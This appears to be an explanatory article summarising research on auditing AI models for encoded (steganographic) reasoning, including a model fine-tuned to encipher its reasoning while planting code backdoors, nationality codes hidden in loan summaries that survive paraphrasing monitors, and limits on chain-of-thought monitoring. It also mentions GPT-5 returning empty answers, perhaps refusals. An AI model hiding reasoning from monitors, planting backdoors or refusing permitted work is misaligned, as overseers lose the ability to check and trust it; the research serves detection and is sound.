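Trusted models also did better when they had longer to think, and they worked out the codewords more often. The researchers then trained another model to rewrite the coded reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap between the trusted model's gain and the receiver's, and penalising it if the receiver's answers got worse. The trusted model's gain rose from about 4 points to 48, while the receiver's stayed at 51. The rewriting model had in effect learned to decode the text. When a rewriting model was trained without the reward for reducing the gap, the gap stayed almost unchanged.

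### When the trusted model does not try

In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. The model solved programming problems while secretly adding a backdoor that a particular input would trigger. The auditing task was to find that input from the enciphered reasoning.

After training on 5,000 examples, the receiver found the input 87% of the time with the text and about 1% of the time without it. An ordinary GPT-4.1 gained 78 points from the same text, a normalised gap of 0.10, so the cipher hid little from a model of the same family. GPT-5, a newer model, gained 30 points, a normalised gap of 0.65.

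GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, perhaps because its safety training discouraged it from working with disguised text, so its score does not necessarily show that it was worse at reading the cipher. An auditor who relied on that score could have mistaken refusals for an inability to read the text and overestimated how well the cipher worked.

With 6,000 training examples, the normalised gap for GPT-5 reached its maximum of 1. But the receiver now found the input only 24% of the time, and the raw gap had fallen from 56 percentage points to 24. All the success rates at this stage are also consistent with a test set of only 17 cases, run five times. The maximum score is therefore weaker evidence of a well-hidden message than the earlier score of 0.65.

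### Comparison with paraphrasing

By April 2026, according to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had publicly reported testing for encoded reasoning. Its researchers have a second model paraphrase the reasoning of a first. They then train two copies of an earlier version of the first model, one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the paraphrases performs worse, the original wording may have carried something useful.

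This test relies on a paraphraser that removes any code but keeps everything else. To see whether such a paraphraser is realistic, Anwar and colleagues planted six codes in summaries of artificial loan applications. The applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, and each code revealed the nationality without naming it. A reader who didn't know the code could reach only about 70% accuracy from the financial facts.

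A paraphraser based on Anthropic's instructions fully removed only one of the six codes. A more aggressive one weakened four but left the other two nearly intact. It also damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries it rewrote, in one case by turning annual expenses into monthly ones. Performance after paraphrasing may therefore stay the same because the code survived, or fall because the paraphraser removed useful facts.

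The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 points. Every set of summaries contained a code, so these figures are evidence that the method can detect codes, but they don't measure how often it raises false alarms. The largest gap arose partly because the trusted model had learned from summaries in a different style, and it reached only 48% accuracy on the coded ones. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap fell from 52 points to about 35.

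### Messages with perfect wording

A sender who knows the natural distribution P exactly can write texts that match it, so no test of the wording can detect the hidden message better than chance. The steganographic gap, which compares how much the text helps the receiver with how much it helps a trusted model, could still reveal that a message is there. Suppose each text hides the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100% and leaves the trusted model's at 50%, the normalised gap is 1. The evidence comes from what the receiver does with the text, much as waste heat could reveal a civilisation whose messages look like noise.

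The gap depends on how useful the hidden content is for answering the auditor's questions, not on its amount. In this example, a single bit per text is enough to produce the largest possible normalised gap. A long message that doesn't help with the questions produces no gap.

Anwar and colleagues also connect their measure to Cachin's definition of security, which compares the distributions of innocent and coded messages. Suppose the auditor's question is whether a message is coded, and half the messages are. The receiver knows the answer and gains 50 points. A trusted model with unlimited computing power can be right at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so it gains TV/2. The normalised gap is therefore

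1 − (TV/2)/(1/2) = 1 − TV.

A distance of 0.1 gives a normalised gap of 0.9, and identical distributions give 1. This shows that the new measure agrees with the old theory. But nobody could run this version on AI reasoning, because the auditor would have to know which texts were coded. The practical version needs other questions with known answers, such as maths problems.

Anwar and colleagues did not test a message with statistically perfect wording, so only the argument above supports the claim that their method can detect one. The method also requires access to the receiver. American codebreakers could not have used it on the Soviet cables without the cooperation of a Soviet clerk. An AI developer is in a much better position, because it can give the same text to its own model and to a trusted one as often as it likes, and check their answers without letting either model act on them.

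### Skill or secret knowledge

A receiver may also gain more from a text because it is a better reader. Anwar and colleagues give an example with no hidden message. A fair coin gives 0 or 1, and the text gives the result plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A receiver that answers 1 whenever the number is above 0.5 is right 69% of the time. A trusted model that can't use the number and always answers 1 is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap comes entirely from the receiver's greater skill.

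A real code can also go undetected when the trusted model is weaker. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the model in the maths experiment, solved 15% of the problems unaided and 93% with plain written reasoning. It gained 78 points, against 59 for the larger model, so the gap was −19 points. With a fifth of the words enciphered, the gap was still about −5 points, because the small model gained so much from the words it could read. The larger trusted model gave a small positive gap at the same level of encoding.

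Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the test with trusted models of different abilities. If the gap disappears as the trusted model gets better, a difference in skill probably explains it. If the gap persists with trusted models at least as capable as the receiver, secret knowledge becomes more likely. This is a sensible check, but GPT-5's empty answers show that a more capable model can produce a larger gap for an unrelated reason. There may also be no equally capable trusted model to compare with a company's newest and strongest model.

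An auditor could also give both models solutions written by people. If the models gain equally from those but unequally from the receiver's own reasoning, a general difference in skill is less likely to explain the gap. This test needs some innocent text, but the text doesn't have to come from the suspect model. The result still wouldn't prove intent, because a model may understand its own habits of expression better than another model does, even if it never tried to hide anything.

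A gain for the receiver doesn't prove that the text contains the reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) re-examines an earlier sign that models could encode their reasoning in unrelated text. Two of seven models answered better when told to do this than in a matched comparison. But when the text was decoded, the steps it was supposed to contain were right no more often than chance, and texts with more accurate steps did not lead to better answers. An auditor who finds a gain could replace each text with one written for a different question. If the receiver still gains as much, the gain doesn't come from information about the question in the text.

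### Choosing where to look

The auditor has to choose a task that the hidden content helps with. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words of the reasoning but left the numbers alone. On a set of mostly scientific and mathematical questions, the trusted model could still use the numbers to find the answers. The gap between it and the receiver was only 2.5 points, so an auditor who checked only the answers would have concluded that the text hid almost nothing. The researchers had also inserted remarks about being tested in half of the texts. When the task was to say whether a text contained such a remark, the receiver was right 87% of the time and the trusted model 49%, a gap of 37 points.

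A watermark that identifies the model would not usually produce a gap either, because knowing which company made the model doesn't help anyone solve a maths problem. Anwar and colleagues accept this because they want to find hidden content that affects decisions. They also prove that no finite list of tasks can rule out every hidden message. Adding a task can only make the audit more thorough, so they suggest testing many tasks based on specific threats, under conditions as close as possible to real use.

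Some designed signals produce no positive gap because every reader can use them. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, and nationality determined the correct decision. The trained model and an untrained copy both reached 88% accuracy at predicting the decision from the summaries. The summaries raised the untrained copy's accuracy by about 22 points and the trained model's by 11, so the gap (the trained model's gain minus the untrained copy's) was negative.

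Neither model gained anything when asked to name the nationality, even though the tone depended on it. An auditor has to get the best performance from both models before trusting a gap between them. Underestimating the trusted model exaggerates the gap, and underestimating the receiver can hide a real one.

The method also can't detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. If the receiver in the earlier example could reach 90% without the text, the text would add nothing and the gap couldn't be positive. OpenAI researchers report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) that models built on better base models are better at solving problems without written reasoning. More broadly, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, finds that frontier models are becoming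 harder to monitor.
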